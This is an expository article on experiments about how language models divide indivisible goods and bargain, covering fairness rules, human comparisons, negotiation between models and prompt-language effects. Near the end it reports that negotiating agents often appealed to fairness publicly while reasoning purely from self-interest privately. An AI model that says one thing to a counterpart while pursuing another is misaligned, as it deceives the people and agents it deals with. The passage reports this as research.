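An even split of money that nobody has earned is envy-free, equitable and maximin. It also has the same total as any other split, so it is consistent with maximizing the total. Models that apply quite different standards of fairness can therefore easily agree on it.

This common answer is not available for indivisible goods, such as a piano or a painting. *FAIRFORMER* (2026), which describes an automated system for allocating such goods, gives the simplest case, in which two people want one valuable item and whoever goes without will envy the other. When people also value the goods differently, the total value depends on who gets what, and rules that divide money the same way lead to different allocations.

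Suppose Ann and Ben have to share three goods, and each spreads 100 points over them:

| | First good | Second good | Third good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 60 | 30 | 10 |
| Ben | 40 | 10 | 50 |

If each good goes to whoever values it more, Ann takes the first two and Ben takes the third. Ann values her share at 90 and Ben values his at 50, and the total of 140 is the highest possible. If Ann takes only the first good and Ben takes the other two, each values their share at 60. This allocation is equitable and maximin, but the total drops to 120.

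Envy-freeness allows both allocations here, whereas in the earlier inheritance example it ruled out the one with the highest total. When Ann has two goods, she values Ben's share at 10, and Ben values hers at 50, the same as his own. When she has one, each values the other's share at 40. Two models that both require envy-freeness could therefore give the second good to different people.

These two models would count as agreeing in a study that checks whether allocations are envy-free, but not in one that compares the allocations themselves. Neither study would show which allocation people prefer. Agreement on a rule, agreement between models and agreement with people need to be measured separately, and the experimental results for the three are quite different.

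### Ten problems for people and four models

Hosseini and Khanna (2025), in *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, gave ten small allocation problems to four models from 2024: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3 70B. The problems came from a questionnaire that the economists Dorothea Herreiner and Clemens Puppe published in 2007, so human answers already existed. Each problem lists what two or three people think each good is worth, and three also include a little money. The divider may throw a good away. Hosseini and Khanna asked for the fairest allocation and told the models that there were no correct or incorrect answers. Each model answered each problem 100 times.

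In one problem, an outsider divides four goods among three people. The table shows the four allocations people chose most often and how much each recipient values their own share.

| Values of the three shares | Rules satisfied | People choosing it | Models with this as their most common answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45, 45, 45 | Equitable | 32.6% | None |
| 48, 60, 52 | Envy-free and maximin | 28.1% | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (57%), GPT-4o (43%) |
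| 48, 40, 52 | Envy-free | 18.4% | Gemini 1.5 Pro (29%) |
| 48, 20, 97 | Highest total | 7.9% | Llama 3 70B (69%) |

People chose the equal allocation more often than any other, but the four models chose it only once in 400 answers, and that answer came from GPT-4o. The models did not agree on an alternative. Even Claude and GPT-4o, which had the same favourite, would both choose it only about a quarter of the time if each answered once (0.57 × 0.43 ≈ 0.25).

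The equal allocation is a slightly strange choice in this problem, because the allocation on the next line gives all three people more. Two of the three would also prefer someone else's share to their own under the equal allocation. There may be a good reason to reject it, so a model's disagreement with people is not in itself evidence of unfairness. The allocation Llama favoured is harder to defend, since it leaves one person with 20 and another with 97.

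In a similar problem, about 26 percent of people chose an equal allocation worth 45 to each recipient, and another 26 percent chose an envy-free one worth 47, 48 and 43. Claude gave the envy-free allocation in 77 percent of its answers. GPT-4o also gave it most often, but in only 29 percent of its answers. Llama and Gemini favoured the allocation with the highest total value, which gave the three recipients 47, 93 and 20.

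Over all ten problems, the percentages of answers that satisfied each rule were as follows. One answer can satisfy several rules.

| | Envy-free | Equitable | Maximin | Highest total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 43.8 | 30.7 | 34.4 | 12.4 |
| GPT-4o | 40.9 | 8.5 | 33.3 | 24.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 51.1 | 7.7 | 24.1 | 17.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 38.6 | 7.9 | 14.4 | 16.8 |
| Llama 3 70B | 25.8 | 6.5 | 13.6 | 36.2 |

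The models came closest to one another on equality, which they achieved in only 7 to 9 percent of answers. GPT-4o satisfied envy-freeness and maximin almost as often as people did, but in every problem without money, the distribution of its answers differed significantly from people's. The envy-freeness rates also need careful interpretation because one problem has 28 envy-free allocations and only one perfectly equal one, so someone dividing the goods without regard to either rule would satisfy envy-freeness far more often than equality.

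Money could have made equality easier to reach. In one problem, giving each of the three recipients a suitable good left them with 45, 40 and 45, and 5 units of money remained to be divided. More than half of the human participants gave all 5 to the second recipient, bringing everyone to 45. GPT-4o did so in 8 percent of its answers, Gemini in 2 percent, and Claude and Llama never did.

Hosseini and Khanna also wrote a problem in which two people agree that one good is worth 60 and the other 40, and there are 50 units of money to share. Giving 15 to the person who gets the more valuable good and 35 to the other would leave both with 75. All the models except GPT-4o tended to split the money evenly, which preserves the inequality between the goods and leaves one person with 85 and the other with 65.

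### Choosing from a menu

The results changed when Hosseini and Khanna listed four or five allocations and asked which was fairest. Most of the listed allocations were the ones people had chosen most often. The list showed who would get which goods but not the total value of each share.

GPT-4o chose the equal allocation more than 60 percent of the time in each of five problems, and Claude chose it more than 70 percent of the time in four of the five. In the problem where the two models had produced the equal allocation once in 200 answers, both now chose it more than 80 percent of the time. Gemini and Llama still almost never chose the equal allocation. Gemini most often chose the allocation with the highest total in all five problems.

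The apparent agreement among the four models therefore disappeared when they were given a menu. GPT-4o and Claude still differed from people, going from choosing equality far less often than people did to choosing it far more often. But the human figure comes from people who had to construct an allocation themselves, and a menu might have changed their answers too.

In another menu, every option was unequal, with gaps between the best-off and worst-off person ranging from 20 to 72 points. GPT-4o chose the smallest gap 89 percent of the time and Claude 73 percent. Gemini chose the largest gap 93 percent of the time and Llama 73 percent. The option with the largest gap also had by far the highest total value, so Gemini and Llama may have chosen it for its total rather than its inequality.

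The menu's description of each option also affected the models' choices. Adding the percentage of people who had chosen each option changed the favourite answer of Gemini, Llama and Claude in two problems. When the researchers instead explained which rules each option satisfied, Gemini, Claude and GPT-4o moved towards maximin allocations and Llama moved towards equal ones. Hosseini and Khanna suspect that the words "maximin" and "equitable" themselves attracted the models.

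### A shared rule or a failure to find the allocation

Claude never produced the equal allocation in the four-good problem, yet usually picked it from a menu. The difficulty of finding that allocation explains this better than a view of fairness alone, which would make the two results look contradictory. Each of the four goods can go to any of three people or into the bin, which makes 4⁴ = 256 possible allocations. Apart from throwing everything away, only one makes the three people equally well off. Finding the highest total takes no search, because the divider can give each good to whoever values it most.

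Hosseini and Khanna tested this by asking the models for an allocation that everyone would value equally, using the problem on which people had split evenly. GPT-4o found one in 13 percent of its answers, Claude in 6 percent, Gemini in 2 percent and Llama never. When the instructions asked for the highest total value, Claude and Gemini found it 96 percent of the time, Llama 77 percent and GPT-4o 39 percent. If a model cannot produce an equal allocation on request, its failure to produce one when asked to be fair is not evidence of how it views equality.

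In their written explanations, the models often handed out goods one by one to people who valued them highly, and some made plain errors. In one published example, GPT-4o gave three people goods worth 47, 48 and 20 and had one good left. It decided to help the person with the lowest total, but then gave the good to the person with 47. If it had followed its plan, the shares would have been worth 47, 48 and 43, which is the envy-free allocation that a quarter of people chose.

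A model that follows a fairness rule should also give the same answer when the goods appear in a different order. When told to answer immediately in a fixed format, Gemini chose the same allocation in 99 of 100 answers to a six-good problem. After the researchers shuffled the goods, it chose that allocation 7 times. The format alone changed Claude's most common allocation in seven of the ten problems, and GPT-4o's in three.

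GPT-4o and Claude produced few equal allocations mostly because they failed to find them. Gemini and Llama passed over equal allocations even when offered them as options, which suggests a preference for the highest total, but they may just have kept matching each good to the person who valued it most. These are all 2024 models. Current models calculate much better and could check all 256 allocations one by one, so repeating the experiment today might well produce more equal allocations.

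### Larger problems and real disputes

In *Fairness Perceptions of Large Language Models*, Cookson, Ebadian and Shah (2026) tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on many more problems, most of them larger. Their standard computer-generated problem had five people and fifteen goods. Since an envy-free allocation may not exist, they measured envy-freeness up to one good, a weaker rule that allows one person to envy another if removing some single good from the other's share would end the envy.

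The fairness score measures how close an allocation comes to meeting the fairness rule. A score of 35 percent means that someone values their own share at only 35 percent of another person's, even after leaving out one good from the other share. GPT-4o averaged 35 percent, Claude 36 and Gemini 17. All three nevertheless reached between 92 and 94 percent of the highest possible total value. For comparison, a standard algorithm that maximizes the product of the values people put on their own shares scored 100 percent on the fairness rule and 86 percent on total value.

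The three models agree here in a way they did not in the ten small problems: when fairness and the total conflict, they give up fairness. (The standard algorithm is not always egalitarian, however. For Ann and Ben it would choose the 90–50 allocation, because 90 × 50 is 4,500 and 60 × 60 only 3,600.)

The design of the problems contributed to this result, because in the standard setting one person's values could add up to more than twice another's. Someone who puts high numbers on everything then receives most of the goods in the allocation with the highest total. As the researchers increased these differences, all three models' fairness scores fell quickly while their totals stayed high.

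Each user of Spliddit, a website for dividing goods, had exactly 1,000 points to distribute among the goods. On 4,835 problems from the site, the models came much closer to envy-freeness up to one good. They also did better than on computer-generated problems in which everyone's values had the same expected total, so the equal budgets cannot be the whole explanation. The real problems were usually small. Cookson, Ebadian and Shah report in *Don't Try This at Home*, an earlier draft of the study, that 68 percent involved three people and 63 percent involved six goods. On the real problems, Claude reached about 95 percent of the highest total and was fairer than an algorithm that maximises the total by giving each good to the person who values it most, so it was not simply following that rule.

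The required answer format may also have pushed the models towards maximising total value. Cookson and colleagues told them to return only the allocation, with no reasoning, and listed the goods one after another, each with a blank for the recipient. Hosseini and Khanna found that a similar format made several models more likely to give each good to whoever valued it most. *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard* (2025) reports a similar effect in an experiment where 20 models handed out work to a simulated community. Many favoured efficiency over an even distribution, and limiting the length of their answers strengthened this tendency.

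GPT-4o's and Gemini's usual answers seem to reflect a trade-off in favour of the total, not just an inability to apply the fairness rule. Cookson and colleagues also described envy-freeness up to one good as a pure number puzzle, without mentioning fairness, people or goods. The two models' fairness scores then held steady as the differences between people's totals grew, but the scores still fell when the instructions gave the same definition and called it fairness. Both models could evidently follow the rule more consistently than they did when asked to be fair. Claude's scores fell even in the puzzle version.

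This is consistent with the failure to find equal allocations, because envy-freeness up to one good is much easier to achieve. People can always reach it by taking turns to pick their favourite remaining item, but no such simple procedure finds an equal allocation.

Describing the people as siblings and the goods as heirlooms, or the people as teams and the goods as machines, barely changed the results. The layout of the numbers mattered more. Listing everyone's values for one good on the same line, instead of one person's values for all the goods, made Claude's and Gemini's allocations less fair but raised their total value, while GPT-4o's answers hardly changed. This layout makes it easy to see who values each good most.

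### Judging one's own share

In *Fair Like Us?* (September 2026), Han, Hosseini and colleagues removed most of the calculation by asking the model to judge a finished allocation from the position of one recipient. Four pirates have divided ten items, and the question gives the respondent's own valuation of their share and, in most versions, of the other shares. The respondent then says whether their share is acceptable, or whether they would like to swap.

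The human answers came from 150 people, mostly in the United States and Canada, who had each judged ten allocations in an earlier study. The researchers asked each model the same questions in the same order. The table gives the percentage of shares that each respondent accepted, counting a refusal to swap as acceptance.

| | Envy-free | Proportional | Maximin share | Envy-free up to one good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
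| People | 81 | 66 | 46 | 39 |
| Phi-4 14B (Microsoft) | 97 | 64 | 19 | 22 |
| Gemma 3 27B (Google) | 74 | 41 | 12 | 20 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (Google) | 94 | 55 | 7 | 15 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 96 | 48 | 0.3 | 5 |
| DeepSeek-70B (DeepSeek) | 82 | 58 | 42 | 34 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (DeepSeek) | 94 | 53 | 10 | 12 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra (OpenAI) | 100 | 47 | 0.7 | 4 |

There are four pirates, so a proportional share is worth at least a quarter of the total to its owner. A maximin share is worth at least as much as the owner could guarantee by sorting the items into four piles and receiving the worst pile. In this experiment, the maximin shares were always worth less than a quarter of the total to their owners, and the owner of a share that was envy-free up to one good always envied another pirate.

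People and models rank the rules in much the same order, but most models distinguish more sharply between them. GPT-5.6-Terra, the newest model in the experiment, accepted every envy-free share and fewer than 1 percent of the maximin shares, while people accepted about half of the maximin shares. DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave similar answers, so advanced models from three developers and two countries apply nearly the same standard. This is better evidence of a shared rule than the allocation experiments provide, because here the models judged shares without having to find an allocation themselves.

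Agreement with people is much weaker. The models matched the corresponding person's answer between 55 and 67 percent of the time. Phi-4, a small model, had the highest rate, and GPT-5.6-Terra matched 61 percent of the time. People often disagreed with one another about the same share, so no fixed rule could have matched them all. The models matched people best when a share was very large or very small, which is also where people agreed with one another.

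The swap question exaggerates the preference for envy-freeness. A selfish respondent has no reason to give up an envy-free share and will always swap for a share they value more, so they would look like a strict believer in envy-freeness. But selfishness about swaps cannot fully explain the models' apparent preference. Models were also less likely than people to call a share acceptable when they envied someone else's, and the gap was larger on the acceptability question than on the swap question.

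Some of the models' swaps look selfish. In one version, respondents knew how everyone valued the shares. When a swap would have helped another pirate at the respondent's expense, people made it 17 percent of the time, Gemma made it 2 percent of the time, and the other six models never did. When a swap would have benefited only the respondent, people made it 72 percent of the time, while Phi-4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.6-Terra made it more than 99 percent of the time. DeepSeek-R1 was the exception, at 35 percent. All seven models made at least 80 percent of the swaps that would have helped both sides, while people made 48 percent of them.

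The wording of the question changed which standard the models applied. Han and colleagues used another language model to classify the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek-70B and Phi-4. When these models were shown only their own share, they mostly checked whether it was worth a quarter of the total. When they were asked about a swap, their reasoning was usually about their own gain, unless the allocation was envy-free. When they were shown everyone's values and asked whether a share was acceptable, they mostly checked for envy.

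Showing models everyone's shares also had opposite effects on different models. Phi-4 accepted 36 percent of shares when it saw only its own user's share and 69 percent of comparable shares when it saw everyone's. GPT-5.6-Terra's acceptance rate fell from 33 to 19 percent, probably because the full list included a share that was better for its user. Two models that agree when each sees only its own user's share might therefore disagree when they see all the shares.

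The researchers tested eleven models, and several departed from the majority. When shown only their own share, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B usually rejected even a proportional one, while Mistral 7B, DeepSeek-8B and DeepSeek-70B were about as lenient as people. DeepSeek-70B's leniency is surprising because DeepSeek made it by training Meta's Llama 3.3 70B on answers from DeepSeek-R1, and both of those models accepted the weaker kinds of share less readily when asked whether a share was acceptable. On maximin shares, DeepSeek-70B differed from DeepSeek-R1 by 32 points, while DeepSeek-R1 was within 10 points of both Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.6-Terra.

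## Bargaining between models from different developers

A responder in the ultimatum game can only accept or refuse, but a bargainer can also make a counter-offer. Two models that favor different splits can therefore still reach a deal if one of them concedes.

Suppose a seller will sell a bicycle for $60 or more, and a buyer will pay up to $100. The $40 between these limits is the surplus, the total gain from trading, and the price determines how they split it. The seller's assistant aims for $90 and the buyer's for $70. If they settle at $88, the buyer gets $12 of the $40, or 30 percent. A researcher who counts deals would record a success, although the assistants settled because the buyer's conceded more, not because they agreed on what the bicycle should cost.

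### Patience and Rubinstein's formula

Conceding makes sense when waiting reduces the value of a deal. In 1982 the economist Ariel Rubinstein analysed a game in which two players take turns proposing how to divide a surplus until one accepts the other's proposal. Each player has a discount factor between 0 and 1, which is the present value of a dollar that arrives one round later. A dollar in the next round is worth 90 cents now to a player with a discount factor of 0.9 and 40 cents to a player with a factor of 0.4, so a higher factor means more patience. Each player cares only about their own payoff and has complete information, meaning that they know the surplus and both discount factors.

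Let d1 be the first proposer's discount factor and d2 the responder's. Let x be the share the first player gets when proposing, and y the share the second player gets when proposing. The second player can refuse, wait a round and get y, which is worth d2 × y today. The first player has to offer exactly that much and keeps the rest, so x = 1 − d2 × y. The same reasoning with the roles reversed gives y = 1 − d1 × x. Substituting the second equation into the first gives

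x = (1 − d2) / (1 − d1 × d2)

If both discount factors are 0.9, the first proposer gets 0.1/0.19, or about 53 percent. If the responder's factor falls to 0.4, the proposer gets about 94 percent. If the proposer is the impatient one, with a factor of 0.4 against the responder's 0.9, it gets only about 16 percent.

This derivation does not assume that the players care about fairness. Two equally patient players split the surplus almost evenly because neither can hold out longer than the other, so an even deal between two models is not in itself evidence that either favours equality.

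### Nine models negotiating a supply contract

Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, tested models on a harder version of this game, in which only the buyer knows whether customers will want about 80 units or about 40. The seller knows only that the two are equally likely. The seller makes the product for $30 a unit, and the buyer resells it for $60. They negotiate the number of units and the total payment.

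The quantity determines the surplus, and the payment divides it. When demand is high, the best order is 80 units and the surplus is about $2,160. Any payment between $2,400 and roughly $4,560 then gives both sides a profit. The agents exchanged offers and messages for up to ten rounds and got nothing if they failed to agree.

The nine models came from OpenAI, Google and the Chinese company Alibaba, which develops Qwen. Liang and Xu ran 9,840 negotiations in all. In the 2,160 core negotiations, each model bargained with a copy of itself (self-play). The table gives the buyer's average percentage of the surplus.

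| Developer | Flagship | Middle tier | Baseline | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 38 (GPT-5.2) | 42 (GPT-5-mini) | 40 (GPT-4o-mini) | 40 |
| Google | 54 (Gemini 3 Pro) | 51 (Gemini 3 Flash) | 44 (Gemini 2.5 Flash) | 50 |
| Alibaba | 91 (Qwen3-Max) | 67 (Qwen3-32B) | 53 (Qwen2.5-14B) | 70 |

Liang and Xu conclude that a model's developer is a better predictor of whether it gets more of the surplus than its capability is. The developers' averages differ a lot, but Alibaba's Qwen models span 39 points, more than the 30-point gap between Alibaba's average and OpenAI's. Qwen2.5-14B divided the surplus much as Google's models did, whereas Qwen3-Max, as seller, kept an average of $131 and left the buyer $1,405. Alibaba is the only Chinese developer in the experiment, so the results cannot show whether other Chinese companies' models bargain the same way.

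The developers' averages also depended on the set-up. In one variation, the agents exchanged only numbers. Liang and Xu report that the order of the developers persisted, but their figures for the individual models give average buyers' shares of 52 percent for OpenAI, 46 for Google and 67 for Alibaba, which puts OpenAI above Google. GPT-4o-mini accounts for most of the change, because its buyers' share rose from 40 to 64 percent without messages. In another variation, which included only OpenAI's models, Liang and Xu doubled the retail price, and the average buyer's share rose from 40 to 53 percent.

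Some flagship models' shares changed less. GPT-5.2's buyers got about 40 percent in both variations, and Qwen3-Max's still got 91 percent without messages. The shares therefore seem to reflect the particular model more than the company that developed it.

### Flagship models against each other

Liang and Xu had the three flagship models negotiate with one another, in both roles, to find out whether a high buyer's share comes from a demanding buyer or a lenient seller. Self-play cannot separate these explanations, since the same model plays both roles. All 1,440 negotiations between different models ended in a deal. The table gives the buyer's percentage of the surplus for each pairing, with the self-play results on the diagonal.

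| Seller | GPT-5.2 buys | Gemini 3 Pro buys | Qwen3-Max buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 37.9 | 54.3 | 59.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 43.0 | 53.9 | 61.2 |
| Qwen3-Max | 66.4 | 79.0 | 91.4 |

In five of the six mixed pairings, the buyer's share fell between the two models' self-play results, and in the sixth it was less than half a point above the higher one. This is consistent with each model keeping its own way of bargaining and the deal being a compromise between them.

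Reversing the roles changed the buyer's share by 7 to 18 points, depending on the pair. For example, the buyer got 59 percent when GPT-5.2 sold to Qwen3-Max and 66 percent when Qwen3-Max sold to GPT-5.2. That 7-point difference understates how differently the two models bargain, because Qwen3-Max is both a demanding buyer and a lenient seller, so the buyer does well in either arrangement. Changing only the seller made a much larger difference. A GPT-5.2 buyer got 38 percent from a GPT-5.2 seller and 66 percent from a Qwen3-Max seller.

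Qwen3-Max got more than Gemini 3 Pro did from each of the three sellers, but Liang and Xu describe Gemini as the strongest buyer in the mixed pairings, where it averaged 67 percent and Qwen3-Max averaged 60. Gemini's average includes its negotiations with Qwen3-Max, the most lenient seller. Qwen3-Max's average does not include that seller, because Qwen3-Max faced it only in self-play.

Two models from the same developer can differ as much as two from different developers. When GPT-5.2 sold to the smaller GPT-5-mini, the buyer got 35 percent of the surplus. When they swapped roles, the buyer got 52 percent. This 17-point difference is near the top of the range for pairings of models from different developers.

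An experiment with slightly older models also gives little support for a developer effect. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) had five models from 2025 haggle over the price of goods from Craigslist and Amazon. Each model bought from and sold to every model, including itself, in a total of 15,000 negotiations. Neither side knew the other's price limit. When there was a price that would benefit both sides, the models reached a deal 86 to 98 percent of the time, depending on the model and its role.

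The division of the surplus varied far more. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash got 12 percent when buying from OpenAI's o3, while o3 got 62 percent when buying from DeepSeek-V3. Averaged over all sellers, o3 got 47 percent as a buyer, Gemini 2.5 Pro 45, DeepSeek-V3 35, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 34 and Gemini 2.5 Flash 24. Google's two models were 21 points apart, while DeepSeek-V3 was within a point of GPT-4.1.

Bergemann and colleagues trace much of o3's success to its opening offers. As a seller, it first asked for about three times its minimum price, while the other models asked for about twice theirs, and it then conceded quickly enough to close the deal. Gemini 2.5 Flash raised its offers fastest as a buyer, yet it got the lowest share and closed the fewest deals.

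*MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026) reports that three older models, GPT-4o and two Gemini 1.5 models, generally reached agreement more often with models from their own series than with others. The flagships' perfect record of reaching agreement suggests that difficulty closing deals with other developers' models has largely disappeared. All these experiments used English prompts, so they cannot show whether prompt language affects bargaining. Experiments with bargaining in Indian languages can test this.

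### Why stated patience accounts for 90 percent

In Liang and Xu's self-play deals, the patience stated in the prompt, expressed as both sides' discount factors, explains 13.8 percent of the variation in buyers' shares. Together with the model's tier, whether demand was high or low, and who proposed first, it explains 15.4 percent. Liang and Xu therefore report that patience accounts for about 90 percent of the explained variation.

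The other 85 percent of the variation is unexplained. The developer was not one of the four factors, so any effect it had is part of that 85 percent. The 90 percent figure is therefore not evidence that patience matters more than the developer.

Patience mattered more than the other three factors because the prompt gave both agents both discount factors and a formula that shrank their payoffs each round, so each could work out who would lose more from delay. A model's tier had less room to affect the division because both sides in self-play are equally capable. The order of proposals made almost no difference, even though the agents were told in the prompt that the proposer gets the larger share. Buyers got 54 percent when they proposed first and 53 percent when they proposed second.

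The table compares the models' average results with the theoretical prediction for this game, which allows for the buyer's private information.

| Buyer's discount factor | Seller's discount factor | Buyer's share, models | Buyer's share, theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.4 | 71 | 91 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 52 | 51 |
| 0.7 | 0.9 | 51 | 25 |
| 0.4 | 0.9 | 40 | 13 |

The more patient side generally did better, as the theory predicts, but by much less than it could have. This tendency towards an even split is not necessarily a sign of fairness, because the averages combine very different results. When both discount factors were 0.9, buyers' average share was close to half, but GPT-4o-mini's buyers got 20 percent and Qwen3-Max's got 90. Agents whose offers barely depended on the discount factors would also produce averages less extreme than the theory predicts, whether or not they favoured equality.

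Liang and Xu also removed discounting from the prompts and the payoffs. Both discount factors in Rubinstein's formula then equal 1 and the formula gives 0/0, so the theory no longer predicts a single division. The developers' averages stayed in the same order, at 40 percent for OpenAI, 49 for Google and 73 for Alibaba, so the differences between them do not depend on how the models handle stated discount factors.

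### Reaching a deal, an efficient deal and an even deal

Haggling over a price only moves money from one side to the other. When a contract has several terms, the bargainers can also increase the total surplus. Suppose a two-year lease is worth $80 a month more to a landlord than a one-year lease, and the longer commitment costs the tenant the equivalent of $30 a month. Choosing the longer lease adds $50 a month to the surplus, and a lower rent can leave both better off. If they discuss only the rent, they can reach a deal and still miss this gain.

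Liu, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *From Chats to Markets*, tested whether models find such gains. Their benchmark, AgenticPay, has 160 tasks in online shopping, food delivery, taxi rides and apartment rental. Each side has private values for terms such as delivery speed, the right to return goods or the length of a lease, and must work out the other side's from the conversation. The models were GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and two models that anyone can download, Qwen3-VL-32B and InternVL3-38B. Each model played both the buyers and the sellers, so the results don't show how models from different developers bargain with each other.

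Only 0.6 to 8.2 percent of the negotiations ran out of time, depending on the model, but the agreed contracts captured on average only 57 to 67 percent of the largest possible surplus. In tasks with several buyers or sellers, Liu and colleagues compared the result with the best possible pairing, so some of the loss may come from agents choosing the wrong partner rather than agreeing on the wrong terms.

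No model reached a contract that was both efficient and reasonably even in more than 8.9 percent of its agreements. Liu and colleagues counted a contract as efficient if it came within 5 percentage points of the largest possible surplus. For evenness, they expressed each side's gain as a fraction of that surplus and required the product of the two fractions to be at least 0.20. This test is lenient, since an even split of the whole surplus scores 0.25 and a 72–28 split still passes. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached an efficient contract most often, in 21 percent of its agreements, but fewer than half of those were also even enough.

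In Liang and Xu's experiment, by contrast, every mixed pair of flagship models captured more than 95 percent of the possible surplus on average, but the split could be very uneven, with the buyer's share ranging from 43 to 79 percent. The contract had only two terms, and the best quantity was fairly easy to find. The efficiency of models' deals therefore depends heavily on the contract.

A deal can leave one side worse off than no deal. Bergemann and colleagues included 200 items for which no price could benefit both sides, so the right course was to walk away. When GPT-4.1 tried to sell such items to o3, it accepted a loss in 11.5 percent of the negotiations. In Liang and Xu's self-play, at least one side accepted a loss in 36 percent of GPT-4o-mini's deals, but in none of the flagship models' deals.

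High acceptance rates can also reflect a willingness to concede. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Manning and colleagues, 2025) compared 216 people with several language models in a trading game. The models made cautious, concessionary proposals that other models usually accepted. People proposed trades that fit common fairness norms, but other people rejected these more often than models rejected each other's. Both groups earned about the same total surplus. Judging fairness by acceptance rates would make the models look fairer than the people, even though the people's proposals followed fairness norms.

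### Why these shares do not measure fairness

Liang and Xu's prompts told each agent to maximise its own payoff. Bergemann and colleagues' prompts set the same kind of goal and added tactics, such as an aggressive opening offer followed by ever smaller concessions. AgenticPay's instructions were milder but still told the seller to try to maximise profit "while being reasonable". The shares in these experiments therefore measure how well a model pursues its side's interests against a given opponent. Qwen3-Max bargained badly when it kept 9 percent as a seller, but this gives no reason to think that it would call 9 percent a fair share.

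The same problem would arise if two siblings each had an assistant negotiate an inheritance for them. The assistants might give identical answers when asked what is fair but still settle on an 80–20 split because one bargains better. They might also give opposite answers and settle on an even split as a compromise.

The agents' statements about fairness during a negotiation are no more reliable. Liang and Xu had another language model compare the agents' public messages with their private reasoning. It labelled about 56 percent of turns as ones where the agent appealed to fairness in public but reasoned purely from self-interest in private. Liang and Xu treat the figure as exploratory because no people checked the labels. Still, an agent instructed to maximise its payoff has an obvious reason to call its own proposal fair.

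To test whether models share a norm of fairness in bargaining, researchers would first have to ask each model separately, without assigning it a side, how the surplus should be divided. They should ask again with the buyer's and seller's positions swapped, to check whether the answer depends on the role. The same models should then negotiate twice, once with instructions to get as much as possible for their own side and once with instructions to reach a division that is fair to both. If a pair's split changes with the instruction, the original split reflected the goal in the prompt at least as much as any view of fairness.

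Both sides would also need to be told the size of the surplus. A seller that has not been told whether customers want 40 units or 80 cannot work out which payment would divide the gain equally, even if it favours an equal division. Both sides should have the same discount factor, or none, so that neither has an advantage from patience. To attribute any remaining difference to developers, researchers would need to test several models from each developer, with every model playing both roles.

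The fairness rules must also give different answers in the case being tested, so the surplus cannot be an unearned windfall. Suppose the seller did two-thirds of the work that created the surplus. Equal division gives the seller 50 percent, and division in proportion to work gives about 67. If one model recommends 50 before bargaining, the other recommends 67, and they then settle near 58, they have split the difference. A researcher who saw only the final deals could mistake 58 percent for a shared norm, although neither model had recommended it.

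## Division tasks repeated in different prompt languages

If the two siblings ask the same assistant about their inheritance, one in English and the other in Punjabi, any difference in the advice cannot come from the developer, because both are using the same model. Several teams have repeated division tasks in more than one language and found that the results change. The size and direction of the change depend on the model, the task and often the exact wording.

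### Bargaining in English, Hindi, Punjabi and Gujarati

*The Language of Bargaining* (Sinha, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested four models from 2024 or earlier: GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo from OpenAI, and Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3.5 Haiku from Anthropic. Each model played three different games against each of the others, in both roles, 30 times per language, for a total of 4,320 games.

The prompt, including the rules, stayed in English throughout the main experiment, and only the language of the conversation changed. For the three Indian languages, the researchers added an English sentence telling the agent that it speaks and bargains only in that language. According to an automatic language detector, the agents used the assigned language in 90 to 98 percent of their turns.

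The table gives the results of the ultimatum game, in which the players divided 100 units.

| Language | Mean first offer | Acceptance rate (%) | Proposer's payoff | Responder's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 43.3 | 93.1 | 62.1 | 36.3 |
| Hindi | 45.1 | 88.3 | 59.4 | 37.0 |
| Punjabi | 38.0 | 86.7 | 63.3 | 33.4 |
| Gujarati | 43.2 | 84.4 | 58.6 | 35.3 |

First offers in Punjabi were significantly lower than in the other three languages, and the second player accepted significantly less often in Punjabi and Gujarati than in English. The lower acceptance rate in Gujarati is more surprising, because first offers were the same as in English. Neither player's final payoff differed significantly from English in any language.

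The players probably ended up with nothing less often than the acceptance rate suggests. If every game without an acceptance paid zero, the average payoffs in Gujarati could add up to 84 at most, but they add up to 94. Sinha and colleagues define the rate as the share of proposals that the second player accepted. Since the games lasted more than two turns on average, the first player may have accepted a counter-offer in some of the games without a recorded acceptance.

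The English games also lacked the added sentence about bargaining, so some of the gap between English and the other languages could come from that sentence rather than from the language. The sentence cannot explain the 7-point gap between Hindi and Punjabi offers, because both conditions included it.

To check that the results did not depend on one phrasing, Sinha and colleagues repeated the ultimatum game with two rewordings of the sentence and a third version written in the Indian language itself. The lower acceptance in Gujarati and Punjabi came back every time, at 69 to 78 percent against 92 to 93 percent in English. Other results were less stable:

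- Punjabi first offers were again the lowest, at 37 to 41 units, but the gap with English was statistically significant in only one of the three versions.
- Responders' payoffs now did differ from English in all three versions, for Punjabi, Gujarati or both. With the first rewording, Punjabi responders got 22 units on average and English ones 35.
- Negotiations in the Indian languages had been longer than in English in the main experiment. When the instruction was in the Indian language, they were shorter.

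In the second game, a seller and a buyer haggled over a surplus of 20 units. The seller's average gain was 7.1 in English and between 7.9 and 8.2 in the Indian languages, but the difference was not significant. In the third game, each player held two kinds of resource and could swap them. The players exchanged about 19 units in each Indian language and 16 in English, a significant difference, but their payoffs were nearly the same in every language.

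Sinha and colleagues interpret the larger swaps as richer exploration in a cooperative game. That interpretation seems generous, because each player's payoff was the number of units they held. The two payoffs added up to 60 in every language, so trading more created no extra value.

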